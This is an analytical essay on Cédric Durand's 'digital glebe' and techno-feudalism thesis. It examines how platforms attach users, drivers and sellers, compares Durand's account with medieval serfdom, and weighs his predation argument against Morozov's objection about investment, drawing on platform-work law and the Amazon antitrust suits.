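# Cédric Durand's "digital glebe": the claim that platforms bind users, workers and firms as land bound serfs

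## What serfdom was, and what Durand takes from it

The "digital glebe" is the French economist Cédric Durand's image for the data and algorithms that platform companies own and on which much of social life now depends. A glebe was the soil of a lord's estate, and a serf had a legal duty to stay on it. Durand claims that people, workers and firms have become attached to digital platforms in a comparable way, and that platform owners can therefore increasingly live off a share of what others produce.

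Durand is a political economist at the University of Geneva who works in the Marxist tradition. He set out the argument in *Techno-féodalisme* (2020), which Verso published in English in 2024 as *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-feudalism*. A short sequel, *Beyond Techno-Feudalism* (Polity, October 2026), covers remedies, including how a society might use the same technologies for democratic and ecological ends.

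Durand's simplest illustration of attachment is Microsoft Word, which he regards as a mild case. He finds the program useful mainly because his publishers, co-authors, students and university administration use it too. Each new user makes it a little more useful to all the others, which economists call a network effect. Good free programs exist, but a writer who switches alone risks garbled files, and there is no simple way to get everyone to switch at once. The result is lock-in, where the difficulty of switching keeps people using a product even when a good alternative is available.

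The word "techno-feudalism" is older than the platforms. Durand found it in *GURPS Cyberpunk*, a 1990 manual for a role-playing game by Loyd Blankenship, who had also written a hacker manifesto. *From Cyberpunk Dystopia to the Techno-Feudalism of Today* (2024), an extract from the English edition, opens in March 1990, when US Secret Service agents searched the offices of the manual's publisher in Austin, Texas, and took the manuscript and three computers. In the manual, techno-feudalism is a bargain people make in a chaotic world, in which firms support and protect their workers in return for service and loyalty. Durand calls this a playful fantasy that doesn't claim to predict anything, and says the parallels he sees with the present prove nothing, but he treats them as a lead to follow.

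### Lords, land and serfs

Medieval peasants consumed most of what they grew. If a village harvests a hundred sacks of grain and needs ninety for food, seed and the upkeep of its ploughs and animals, the remaining ten are its surplus. Following the historian Georges Duby, Durand describes the feudal order as a way of extracting these small surpluses from many poor households for a very small group of lords, who spent them on luxury, war and maintaining a following.

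The central institution was what the historian Alain Guerreau calls *dominium*, in which the same lord held power over the land and over the people living on it. Political and economic authority were hard to tell apart, because the lord who collected the dues also judged disputes, kept order and led the fighting. Bishops and monasteries were also lords in the full sense, and held between a quarter and a third of the land, depending on the region and the century.

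Serfdom was only one form of dependence within this order. Unlike a slave, a serf was not the lord's property, but he could not leave the estate, he faced restrictions when he married or left an inheritance, and the lord had more discretion over his labour services than over those of other peasants. The digital glebe is modelled on a minority even of the medieval rural population, since Durand puts serfs at 10 to 20 percent of it. He still takes serfdom as the core of feudalism because the economists and Marxist historians he is arguing with do so. He grants that the choice is historically disputable but finds it fruitful for theory.

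Whether serfdom was a bargain matters for the analogy, since platform users also get something in return. The economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas argued in 1971 that it was. They held that in a lawless countryside where only some men had arms and training, peasants gave a definite amount of labour in exchange for protection and justice. Durand accepts the lawlessness and the unequal arms as fair simplifications but criticises the rest of their account.

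North and Thomas treat protection as a public good, which covers the neighbours as soon as it covers one family. Durand answers that villages lay outside the castle walls, room inside was limited, and the lord could turn people away. North and Thomas also assume that a peasant could leave for a better lord. But he would have had to travel dangerous roads with his tools and enough food to last until the next harvest, then clear new land, probably watched by another armed man offering protection. Finally, they assume that the terms between lord and peasant were safe from arbitrary change. Durand sides instead with the historian Robert Brenner, who held that arbitrary exactions, together with control over peasants' movements, were what distinguished serfdom.

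Much of what kept serfs on the land was economic rather than legal. A serf whom nobody pursued would still have had no food for the journey and no cleared field at the end of it. Durand later applies this economic difficulty of leaving to platforms. The lord's power to punish a runaway is harder to apply to them.

### Guy Bois's formula

Durand bases his definition on the idea of a mode of production, a way of producing that characterises a whole society. A mode of production has two components. The labour process covers who works, with what tools and under whose direction. The relation of appropriation covers the methods by which people who do not produce obtain part of the surplus.

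Guy Bois, a historian of late medieval Normandy, defined feudalism as "the hegemony of small individual production" plus a "seigneurial levy ensured by a constraint of political (or extra-economic) origin". Durand quotes this definition again in *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* (2022), a reply to his critic Evgeny Morozov.

The first half of the formula describes how peasants work. A peasant household has its own tools and often its own animals. It tills its plot as it sees fit, makes many of the things it needs, and cares more about security than about sales. Households cooperate little in production, and output per person stays low.

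A household that can feed itself has no economic reason to hand over anything to the lord, so the lord has to rely on force, or on courts and customs backed by force. Marxists call this extra-economic coercion, and it is the second half of the formula. A wage worker who has neither land nor machines, by contrast, must find an employer or go hungry, so the employer needs no soldiers to bring him to the factory.

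Durand keeps only half of Bois's formula, the levy. In his 2022 reply he accepts that small individual production has not come back. People depend on one another's work more than ever, for food, heating and communication networks, and time spent online adds to that dependence. But if a few firms monopolise the means of coordinating other people's activity, he argues, their income is a kind of fee or tax on that activity, "much closer to a road toll" than to the price of a thing sold. The levy alone is a narrow basis for the word "feudal", and even the levy fits loosely, because Bois's version depends on political constraint, whereas a toll may depend on nothing more than owning the only road.

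### Slavery, feudalism and capitalism compared

To bring out what is peculiar to feudalism, Durand compares it with plantation slavery and with capitalism on five points.

| | Plantation slavery | Feudalism | Capitalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the means of production? | Slaveholders | Lords own the land, peasants their tools | Capitalists |
| Is labour free? | No | No | Yes |
| Who organises the work? | The owner, collectively | The producer, individually | The owner, collectively |
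| How does the surplus change hands? | Within production itself | Separately from production | Within production itself |
| Does productivity grow? | Little | Little | Systematically |

Feudalism and capitalism differ on every line, while slavery and capitalism agree on three. Durand points to the sugar plantation of the late eighteenth century, where the owner set the pace of work and coordinated the gangs much as a factory manager later would. Labour under capitalism is "free" in that wage workers can choose their employer, but they cannot do without one, so they depend on capitalists as a class rather than on any particular capitalist.

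The line on productivity follows from the others. A capitalist faces competitors, pays workers and can dismiss them, so a machine that saves labour is worth buying. A lord had no wage bill to cut. When yields fell, it was easier to press the peasants harder than to reorganise the farm, and peasants who had surrendered their surplus could not buy the animals that would have ploughed and manured the fields. Lords spent their money on display, arms and more land. The historian Perry Anderson argued that war could bring them quicker returns than farming. All this is a deliberate simplification. Durand cites Isaac Johsua, who traces the growth of the tenth to thirteenth centuries to lords who did invest, in ploughs and mills; he counts such investment as important to the history of feudalism but not as part of what defines it.

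Durand's later argument relies most on how lords took the surplus from serfs. If a serf works four days a week on his own plot and two on the lord's, everyone can see which days he works for the lord. In a factory, the worker produces both his wage and the owner's profit in the same hours at the same machine, and nothing marks the point where he has earned his keep and begins to work for the owner. When a levy is separate from the work, the person who collects it also doesn't need to manage the work.

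Durand uses "rent" to mean income that someone draws from the total surplus by controlling something scarce, with little involvement in producing that surplus. One of his examples is a firm that buys patents, makes nothing with them and charges others to use the knowledge. In his account, labour still produces the surplus, and platform owners take a share of what other people produce. He does not think that data or information create value by themselves, and here he disagrees with the philosopher McKenzie Wark, whose account of a new ruling class starts from the ownership of information.

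Durand links the glebe to the levy. Dependence on the digital glebe, as translated in Darcillon's review *Digital Serfs* (2023), "determines the capacity of the dominant class to capture the economic surplus". Durand's term for appropriation based on this dependence is predation. If users and firms could leave easily, an owner who raised the levy would lose them, and the argument from attachment to predation would fail.

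### A hypothesis with a threshold

Durand calls this a hypothesis. The 2020 book presents it as a wager that knowing the traits of feudalism may help make sense of changes in capitalism, and that feudal logics might paradoxically resurface in societies where production for the market has become the norm. Two years later, Durand described the likeness to medieval Europe and Japan as "distant and incomplete".

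Durand is less consistently cautious than these disclaimers suggest. In the same book he states flatly that the big digital services are fiefs from which nobody escapes, a few paragraphs after conceding that consumers can live without them at some social cost. The summary on Verso's page for the translation goes further, describing an economic order in which "capital has abandoned production to focus on predation". Anyone who knows the argument only from that summary will mistake a conjecture for a finding.

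Durand proposes a threshold for deciding whether capitalism has ended: "When appropriation exceeds capitalist exploitation, the system will have mutated." For him, techno-feudalism would require a general retreat from production as the source of owners' surplus, across the whole world economy. Finance outgrowing industry in one country would not be enough. The Dutch Republic drifted from production into finance after its seventeenth-century Golden Age, yet dues to lords did not return to the Dutch countryside, and its wealthy families put money into England's industrial rise.

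He leaves open whether the world has crossed that threshold. He also conceded in 2022 that economists lacked the statistics and methods to test his proposed mechanisms rigorously and exhaustively. The hypothesis is as hard to refute as to confirm, because nobody can measure the threshold.

Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister who wrote *Technofeudalism*, told Fortune (2024) that it took him years to accept that "capitalism is dead". In WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024), he described its successor as "one step ahead of capitalism" and Apple's 30 percent commission on apps as a form of ground rent. On ZNetwork, he rejects the idea that data is the new land, which is close to Durand's glebe, and argues that the big firms owe their power to machines built to modify behaviour.

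## How users, workers and firms become attached to platforms

Durand's account of attachment starts from a feedback loop. When people use a digital service, they leave traces such as search terms, voice samples or ratings. The firm pools these traces to improve the service, which attracts more activity and produces more traces. Each user also builds up a personal history on the platform, including contacts, past searches, browsing habits, passwords and addresses. In *Technoféodalisme*, Durand (2020) describes users as captives of the platform where they have deposited this history. He adds that platform firms gain by limiting how well their services work with competitors', because a closed system keeps users and their data inside.

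Data ties users to a platform in two ways. Smaller rivals are at a disadvantage because they have less pooled data with which to improve their services. Switching even to an equally good rival is also inconvenient, because users have to start again without their personal history. A law that lets people take their own files elsewhere loosens the second tie but not the first, because the platform keeps the pooled data.

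### How users' own power comes back to them

Durand takes the social theory behind this from the French philosopher Frédéric Lordon. In *Imperium* (2015), Lordon argues that any large group produces something more than the sum of its members, such as shared beliefs and institutions. These govern all the members, who no longer recognise them as their own work, though everyone contributes to them. Lordon calls this "immanent transcendence", because it arises within the group yet stands above it. On this view, an institution's authority is the group's own power, which the institution has captured.

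Durand thinks large collections of data work the same way. A navigation app tracks thousands of drivers, finds a traffic pattern that none of them could have seen alone, and sends advice back to each one. Drivers who follow the advice benefit from what all the others have revealed, but the firm decides what the advice is for. Durand concludes that individuals become more capable and less autonomous at the same time. He calls this domination because the firms pursue their own ends, which may have nothing to do with what the users would choose together. A small group can understand and steer its common arrangements, but in a very large group this becomes a job for data scientists.

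Durand uses this theory to correct Shoshana Zuboff, the sociologist who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. He reads her as assuming that people are autonomous until platforms intrude on them. Durand holds that society always shapes people, so he objects to who controls the shaping.

Lordon's theory isn't specific to platforms, however. A language also comes from everybody and constrains everybody, and nobody can opt out of it. Platforms differ from languages because they are privately owned, and an owner has power over users only to the extent that they can't take their activity elsewhere. Lordon has since criticised the techno-feudal hypothesis, and Durand replies partly to him in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025).

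### Users: from Word to Google Maps

Durand's mild example is Microsoft Word, which relies little on the data loop. People keep using it mostly because other people do. He cites a 2016 figure of 1.2 billion users of Microsoft's Office programs, any of whom might exchange documents with one another. Each has also spent time learning the menus and forming habits. Word has been spreading since 1983, and Durand thinks this head start explains its survival better than its quality does.

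Google Maps shows how users' data can improve a service and give them a reason to keep using it. The app can suggest the fastest route because other people's phones are reporting their positions at that moment. If Google also analyses a user's email and calendar, it may know the destination before the user types it. A competitor with an equally good map could still give worse directions because it lacked position data from phones on the road.

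Google Maps also draws in other firms. In 2005 Google opened an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets outside programs use a platform's data and functions. A property website, for example, could show its listings on Google's map instead of making its own. In return, Google received data on how people used the listings. Durand, who takes this example from the media scholar Jean-Christophe Plantin and colleagues, contrasts it with the original design of the World Wide Web, where anyone could publish and link through a common protocol. Developers who build on a platform must either commit to it or maintain several versions of the same product.

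Durand recalls that when Facebook failed for a few hours in several American localities in the summer of 2014, people swamped the emergency services with calls. He uses the episode to show how indispensable platforms have become, and infers that societies should treat them as infrastructure, like railways or the electricity grid. But people can be upset by a brief outage even if they could replace the service.

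### Can users leave?

Durand compares a user who wants to leave a platform with a runaway serf. A serf who escaped faced an isolated life on an allod, a plot he owned outright, at the edge of the known world. Durand considers both cases problems of exit costs, though on different scales. The comparison fits someone who gives up digital services altogether and stops hearing about parties and school meetings, but it fits much less well when someone switches to a comparable search engine in under a minute.

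The standard counterexample to the claim that platforms bind their users is MySpace, which was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, before Facebook marginalised it. Durand raises the case himself in his 2022 reply to Morozov and grants that a firm that grows virally can collapse the same way. He answers that the leading firms now invest to accumulate data, software and computing centres on a scale that smaller firms can hardly match.

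This may explain why a new Facebook would have a harder time today, but it doesn't explain how MySpace's users left together without anyone organising it. They probably didn't have to leave all at once, because a second account is free and people could use both networks until enough of their friends had moved. Durand could fairly reply that they still ended up on another platform and had only changed lords. But he would then be describing dependence on platforms in general, whereas a serf was bound to one estate.

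Experimental evidence suggests that switching costs matter less in web search than Durand supposes. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports a field experiment with American desktop users. When the researchers made Google users choose actively between search engines, the market share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which implies that the effort of switching was not what kept most people with Google. The team also paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted preferred to keep using it. When the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing, many users never changed it back. Habit and untested beliefs about quality seem to explain a good part of Google's position, and both are much weaker ties than prohibitive switching costs. Search is a favourable case for Durand's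 critics, however, because people do not need their friends to use the same search engine.

The European Union has tried to make platforms easier to leave by law. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to let users transfer their data to other services continuously and free of charge. Durand wrote in 2020 that users could seldom recover their data at all, a claim the law has made out of date, at least in Europe. The Act also requires the biggest messaging services to exchange messages with smaller ones that request it. This interoperability rule matters more for his argument because it would let people leave a service without losing the contacts who stay.

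The messaging rule had a slow start. WhatsApp announced its first connections to outside apps in Europe only in November 2025, and the two apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, were little known. The rule doesn't cover social networks. Someone who leaves Instagram can take her photos, but she can't keep following her friends there from a rival app. Among ordinary users, Durand's claim is therefore most convincing for social networks and messaging, where connections to other people keep users attached.

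### Workers: taking orders and being dependent

Uber is Durand's main example of how workers become attached to platforms. At the end of 2018 it had 3.9 million drivers, and courts and legislators were arguing over whether they were employees or independent contractors. The dispute was mainly about money, as employee status would have raised Uber's costs in the United States by 20 to 30 percent, according to an estimate Durand cites. Uber could defend contractor status by pointing to drivers' freedom to choose their hours, which they do value. A 2019 study co-authored by an Uber economist estimated that this flexibility was worth 40 percent of their earnings.

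Whether drivers are legally employees depends on subordination, meaning work under someone else's orders. Durand finds plenty of control in the app. Uber follows each trip in real time, sets fares by an opaque method, forbids drivers to take customers' contact details and can deactivate their accounts. Passengers' ratings add to the pressure. But Uber can adjust much of this. In early 2020, when a Californian law threatened to turn drivers into employees, Uber changed the app in that state. Drivers could now see a trip's destination and estimated price in advance and refuse it without risking a penalty. In a few cities, they could also try setting their own price.

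Those changes reduced subordination, but drivers needed the app as much as before. Durand therefore distinguishes subordination from economic dependence. A driver can give someone a lift without the platform, but on his own he can't find a passenger three streets away within a minute or reassure a stranger with several thousand ratings. He depends on the platform because he can't provide a service of the same quality without it, and according to Durand this is why the platform can profit from his work.

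French social law already recognises something similar. Those who commission work from artists and authors contribute to the creators' social security because they profit from that work, even if they give no orders.

Durand's distinction is useful, but it doesn't establish that drivers are bound to Uber in particular. He acknowledges that they can move to another platform at any time, and a driver who keeps both the Uber and Lyft apps open is much like a wage worker choosing between employers.

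Some workers also depend on platforms much more than others. In *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*, Fong (2026) guesses that the United States has about 2.5 million rideshare drivers and, extrapolating from one study of Uber drivers, that roughly a fifth of them work more than 35 hours a week. The other four fifths would presumably lose less by giving up the app. Lee Martinez, a Sacramento driver interviewed in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026), has driven for Lyft for about nine years and says that drivers' share of each fare has shrunk. Durand would expect an attached worker to stay despite a shrinking share, but one driver's account can't show whether he stayed because he had no better option.

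### What the law now says about platform workers

In November 2020, two months after Durand's book came out, California voters approved Proposition 22, which exempted drivers from the state's employee law. Platform companies had spent over $200 million promoting it. California Workplace Law Blog's *Assembly Bill 1340 California gives gig drivers the right to organize* (2025) describes a law, signed on 3 October 2025, that lets drivers bargain collectively. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes the system as "accommodating Proposition 22", so drivers can bargain without becoming employees.

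The state labour board certified the California Gig Workers' Union on 9 September 2026, after finding that at least 30 percent of active drivers supported it. According to Leathley, its organisers still had to survey drivers before negotiating a first contract. Rideshare Drivers United, another drivers' organisation, warns in *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026) that bargaining alone won't be enough against "secretive algorithms" and "constantly changing pay systems". British Columbia instead passed a law in 2023 that made platform workers employees. About 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria then unionised, and in April 2026 they won what Fong calls the first contract of its kind in North America.

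About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the 2024 Platform Work Directive into national law, but only four of the 27 met the deadline (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). They were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). France was still drafting its legislation the day before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

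The directive's main rule is a presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the platform has to prove that the worker is self-employed, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains. Because this is a test of subordination, a platform might escape it by loosening control, as Uber tried to do in California, while its workers remain just as dependent on it.

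Other parts of the directive relate more closely to what Durand describes. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions. The self-employed have these rights too. The directive also gives workers a right to take their ratings and reviews to another platform, which would make it easier to start again if the new platform takes them into account.

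### Firms: a constraint Durand calls absolute

Durand treats the constraint as relative for consumers but calls it absolute for producers, among whom he counts businesses and platform workers. Darcillon describes the difference as one of penalties, with consumers risking social marginalisation and producers risking exclusion from the market.

Durand argues that every business now has to work inside some digital environment, which collects data from its activity and supports it in return. This is nearly true in rich countries, but "absolute" is too strong a word for this kind of dependence. Firms also need electricity, and that doesn't make them captive to one supplier. Durand allows that a producer can sometimes change provider, but he argues that network effects, retraining and the difficulty of recovering data make switching so expensive that it rarely happens. If he is right, these switching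 costs would give a particular platform owner power, though how far the claim holds will differ from one trade to another.

Durand's example of this tie is a supplier to Walmart, the American retail chain. Data on the supplier's stock go into Walmart's information system, whose data determine what Walmart orders next. Durand says it is hard to distinguish what the supplier gives the system from what it gets back. The supplier can hardly withhold its data and keep the orders. But suppliers depended on large retailers long before such systems existed, and the system has probably strengthened that dependence more than created it.

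Amazon's marketplace is a better-documented case. In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and 17 states sued the company. The FTC alleged that many sellers pay Amazon close to half of their revenue once advertising and delivery are added to the basic selling fees. It also alleged that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices on other websites, for instance by making their products harder to find.

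If that is right, the second allegation matters more for attachment than the first. A seller who wants to leave gradually would naturally start by offering a discount on her own site, where she pays Amazon nothing. If the discount loses her the customers she still has on Amazon, she can't afford to build an alternative. The figure of one half needs more care because it includes delivery and advertising, which sellers would have to buy from someone anyway. Amazon denies that it has broken the law.

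No court has yet decided the case. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides have filed their final pretrial answers for a trial before a judge in Seattle on 29 March 2027. That date may change, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a Californian case should postpone it. At the end of August 2026 the FTC and 22 states brought another suit, alleging that Amazon secretly overcharged its advertising customers by more than $20 billion (Law360, *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*).

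Knox (2026) reports in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* that sellers say Amazon's fees and policies have got worse since 2023. Durand's theory predicts worsening terms without a mass departure, but the same pattern would appear if selling on Amazon remained profitable despite the fees. The trial may help to settle which explanation is correct.

Of the three groups, firms fit Durand's claim best, especially small firms that find most of their customers on a single marketplace. Shoppers can compare prices on another site, and many drivers can open a second app, but a seller who leaves Amazon can't take its shoppers with her. *Coordonner pour dominer*, a review of Durand's book in Contretemps, objects that platforms dominate users, whereas lords dominated peasants at work. The objection is fair to Durand's examples of Word and Google Maps, but it has less force against marketplaces, where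 the people with the most to lose by leaving are those who earn their living there.

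## Whether platforms live by predation or by production

A platform that people can't easily leave can charge them more, but they may still be paying for something useful. So Durand has to show that platform owners' income comes out of what other people produce. His argument begins with the economics of data.

### Why Durand compares data with land

Firms capture original data at particular points, such as phones, cars, machine tools and household sensors. Durand compares these points to oil wells because their number is limited, as is people's attention. Once a firm has the data, it can copy and reuse them for almost nothing. US data centres used about 70 billion kilowatt-hours in 2014, or 1.8 percent of the country's electricity, which Durand treats as a minor cost.

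He sets this combination against two older means of production:

| | Scarcity | Returns as the owner expands |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Absolute | Falling |
| Industry | Relative | Rising |
| Digital | Absolute | Rising without limit |

A landlord who expands has to take on poorer fields, so each new one yields less. When a platform adds a source of data, however, its existing data becomes more useful, and the platform can then serve another million people at little extra cost.

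Durand analyses competition in an industry by asking what the next investor would have to pay, an approach he takes from the economist Anwar Shaikh. Oil costs about $4 a barrel to extract in Saudi Arabia and $40 in the newer oil sands of Alberta, so a late entrant pays more. In car making, by contrast, the newest factory has the best machines and the lowest costs. A newcomer to digital services faces higher costs, as in Alberta, because established firms already hold the best sources of data. Those firms can also afford the poorer sources, which are worth more combined with their existing data than alone.

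Durand argues that large firms buy small ones partly to remove future rivals, but also because the small firms' technology is worth more inside a larger firm. His example is Siri, the voice assistant. A research institute linked to Stanford developed it with US military funding, and a start-up released it in February 2010. Apple bought the start-up a few months later and built Siri into its own products.

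Siri's later history gives less support to Durand's argument. Apple fell behind in AI despite its data and its hundreds of millions of users, and in January 2026 it announced that Google's Gemini models would power a new version of the assistant. The comparison with oil is also imperfect, because Apple and Google can both record the same car journey, while a barrel of oil can be pumped only once. And copying a map or a search index costs little, but a chatbot has to compute every answer. US data centres used 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's total, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

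### Four kinds of rent

Durand calls the resulting power intellectual monopoly, meaning lasting, exclusive control of knowledge, data or software that others need in order to produce. He builds on the economist Ugo Pagano, who used a similar term for the effects of stricter patent and copyright law. A patent owner can stop people in many countries from using an idea, whereas the owner of a machine can only keep others from using that one machine.

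Legal rights of this kind are the first source of rent. In *Intellectual monopoly in global value chains* (2019), Durand and the economist William Milberg also examine rents that arise when one firm coordinates production spread across many countries.

One of these rents comes from natural monopoly, as with a railway. A bigger network is more useful, the track costs the same however many trains run, and the money spent laying it can't be recovered, so a single operator is cheaper than several. Durand sees the same logic in Apple, which gave up its factories in Colorado in 1996 and Sacramento in 2004 but still controls almost every step from design to retail. Its suppliers gain from belonging to a well-run chain, but they also depend on it, which lets Apple take a large share of the proceeds.

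Another rent comes from unequal economies of scale. Suppose a phone's software costs a one-time 1,000 to write and assembly costs 10 per phone. If the chain makes 100 phones, each activity costs 10 per phone. If it makes 1,000, assembly still costs 10 per phone but software costs only 1. Unless prices change, the whole gain from growth goes to the firm that owns the software.

The last kind, which Durand calls dynamic innovation rent, comes from data gathered along the chain. Walmart collects data from 245 million customers and more than 17,500 suppliers. Each supplier can see sales of its own products, while Walmart can see sales of every supplier's products and use the data to improve its business. Siemens, the German engineering company, does something similar with sensors in the machines it sells.

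This classification explains well why some firms in a chain earn more than others, but it fits poorly with Durand's definition of rent, which requires that the recipient have little involvement in production. The chain needs someone to write the software and coordinate the suppliers, so a firm that does this work is involved in production even if it is overpaid.

### When a fee is predatory

In Durand's account, firms compete for shares of the surplus that labour produces. Some ways of competing also enlarge the total, for instance by making goods more cheaply. Others, including predation, only move surplus from one owner to another. The gains then at best equal the losses, and they fall short if the struggle itself uses up resources.

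Durand takes much of his account of predation from Thorstein Veblen, the American economist who wrote *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). Veblen argued that a class can live regularly by predation only when production has become efficient enough to leave a margin worth fighting over. Technical progress and predation can therefore grow together. For Durand, predation also involves domination, so he counts a mafia boss as a predator but not a pickpocket. The boss may even protect his victims, whose only real defence is to get away.

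In a competitive economy, if too much money goes into predation (capturing other people's surplus), production should become more profitable by comparison and draw investment back. Durand thinks attachment disrupts this correction because customers who can't leave keep paying. Investment then goes into what he calls "forces of predation", meaning assets that extend an owner's control, at the expense of assets that increase production.

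It is hard to tell predation from production, as an invented example shows. Sellers produce a surplus of 100 and pay a platform 15. The platform then raises its take to 30.

| | Sellers' surplus before the fee | Platform's take | Left to the sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| Only the fee changes | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| The platform adds a delivery service that sellers value highly | 120 | 30 | 90 |
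| The platform adds a delivery service of modest value | 105 | 30 | 75 |

If only the fee changes, the extra 15 is a pure transfer. With the better delivery service, the same fee buys the sellers something worth more than it costs them. The last row is difficult because the platform has raised output but left the sellers worse off than at the start. They would refuse the deal if they could keep the old terms, so the platform is both producing and preying. The example leaves out the platform's own costs. If delivery costs the platform 15 to provide, the higher fee brings no extra profit.

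An outsider can look up the fee, but not what the sellers would have earned without the service. Amazon's critics and defenders disagree about those earnings. Socialist Project's *A Prime Competitor* argues that Amazon's power comes from constant competition, and that selling through it lets other companies raise profits and cut costs "even despite the fees it charges". That would put those companies in the third row. Sellers who complain of worsening terms would put themselves in the second or the fourth.

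### The evidence Durand offers

Durand takes his profit figures from the economists Leila Davis and Joao Paulo de Souza. In the 1970s, US companies at the 90th percentile of profitability made 2.1 times the median profit. By 2017 they made more than six times the median, and most of the increase had come since 2000.

Durand points out that the gap disappears when profits are measured against total assets, including financial and intangible ones. He regards this as a further sign of trouble, because large cash holdings suggest that firms can't find enough to invest in, and large stocks of intangibles suggest that they grow by buying other firms. A simpler reading is that the leading companies have more capital than conventional measures count, and earn fairly ordinary returns on it. The figures cover US corporations in general, so they can't show that platforms in particular are responsible.

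Ownership of intangible assets has become very unequal. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, found that the 1 percent of firms with the most intangible assets held $1,612 billion in 2004 and $8,859 billion in 2023. The bottom half's holdings rose from $13 billion to $36 billion. SOMO also found that the biggest firms spend less on suppliers and pay out more to shareholders, which is closer to what we would expect if they lived by predation. But a firm can also spend less on suppliers because it makes more of its own inputs.

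Durand's most direct test is a study of retailing he wrote with Céline Baud. *Profit-making, costs, and investments in the digitalization of retailing* (Durand and Baud, 2023) compares the accounts of Walmart, Amazon and the French chain Carrefour from 1995 to 2019 and traces how each adopted digital technology. Durand and Baud chose Walmart as the industry leader, Carrefour as its main historical rival and Amazon as the newcomer. An earlier version, *Making profits by leading retailers in the digital transition* (Baud and Durand), concentrates on how the companies spread fixed costs.

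Walmart stayed profitable while investing less, which Durand attributes to its shift to digital technology. Amazon opened its services to outside sellers so that more sales would help cover its fixed costs. From these two cases, Durand concludes that control over coordination is starting to replace production and sales as a source of profit.

The Walmart result fits that conclusion, though a retailer would also invest less once it had built most of its shops. The Amazon result is weaker evidence, because companies have long made money by renting out spare warehouse capacity, and the sellers get storage and delivery in return. The study covers three companies, and their accounts don't separate what Amazon earns by being useful from what it earns by being hard to leave. This is an example of the problem Durand admits, that economists lack the statistics for a rigorous test.

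### Morozov's objection: rentiers don't build on this scale

Evgeny Morozov argued in Le Monde diplomatique (2025) that the big technology companies behave like capitalists under pressure. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to put $320 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, up from $246 billion the year before. A lord with a secure income from his land would have had no reason to invest on that scale.

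Prices followed the same pattern. Musk's company xAI undercut its established rivals, and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a powerful model built at very low cost. OpenAI then cut its own prices, including by 80 percent for its flagship model o3. Investors criticized even Apple, despite its App Store commissions, for being late to AI.

Morozov also objects that critics focus too much on consumers and too little on what technology companies sell to other businesses. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents computing power to about two million organisations. Netflix pays AWS an estimated $1 billion a year for what Morozov regards as machinery it needs. He compares Amazon to a firm that spends a fortune on a combine harvester to help farmers bring in more grain. Durand, restating the argument, compares cloud services to industrial equipment from Siemens. The comparison is odd because he also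 lists Siemens among the firms that draw rent from data.

Morozov's figures for AWS can support either side. The division brings in 17 percent of Amazon's revenue and 58 percent of its operating profit, so it earns nearly seven times as much per dollar of sales as the rest of the company. Some of that profit must pay for expensive buildings and chips, and some may come from customers who would find it costly to move their systems elsewhere. But Netflix had revenue of $39 billion in 2024, so its AWS bill came to about 2.5 percent of sales, a light burden if it is counted as tribute.

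### Durand's reply: look at the whole economy

In December 2025 Durand answered that Morozov was looking at companies and ignoring the economy around them. Combined net private investment (new investment minus wear and tear on existing equipment) in the euro area, Britain and the United States collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and has not recovered, although technology companies invested heavily throughout. Productivity growth has been declining since the mid-1990s. Durand argues that if the digital giants were renewing capitalism, the results should be visible by now.

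He also denies that heavy spending shows what kind of competition is involved. Feudal lords spent lavishly on castles, wars and feasts to outdo one another. He argues that when technology companies invest in control, the fees they collect reduce other businesses' expected profits, so those businesses invest less.

This mechanism is possible, but the figures don't establish it. Durand's own chart of investment in rich countries shows a decline that began in the 1970s, decades before Google or Facebook existed. The United States had a decade of unusually fast productivity growth from about 1995, much of it linked to computers. Durand concedes that inequality, finance, international competition, and monetary and fiscal policy affect the outcome, yet he says that weak investment and productivity are "enough to invalidate Morozov's thesis". They count against the idea that technology companies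 are reviving the economy as a whole, but they don't show that those companies are rentiers, because capitalist economies have stagnated before for other reasons.

Regional comparisons don't much support Durand's argument either. If platform fees were a major cause of stagnation, one might expect the United States, where the platforms are most entrenched, to do badly. According to the European Central Bank, output per hour rose by about 7 percent in the United States between late 2019 and mid-2024, compared with only about 1 percent in the euro area. US productivity then grew by more than 2 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Durand describes countries without their own digital industry as undergoing a new kind of colonisation, so he could reply that Europe pays the tribute and the United States receives it, although American retailers and manufacturers pay the same companies.

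AI spending has grown enough to affect the national statistics that Durand relies on. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. As of February 2026, the four companies that Morozov cites forecast roughly $650 billion in combined capital spending for the year. The International Energy Agency expects $4 trillion in data center-related investment by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, November 2026, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Total investment could therefore recover while investment outside technology stays weak, and Durand's argument would then depend on the figure for investment outside technology.

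### Does heavy investment mean production?

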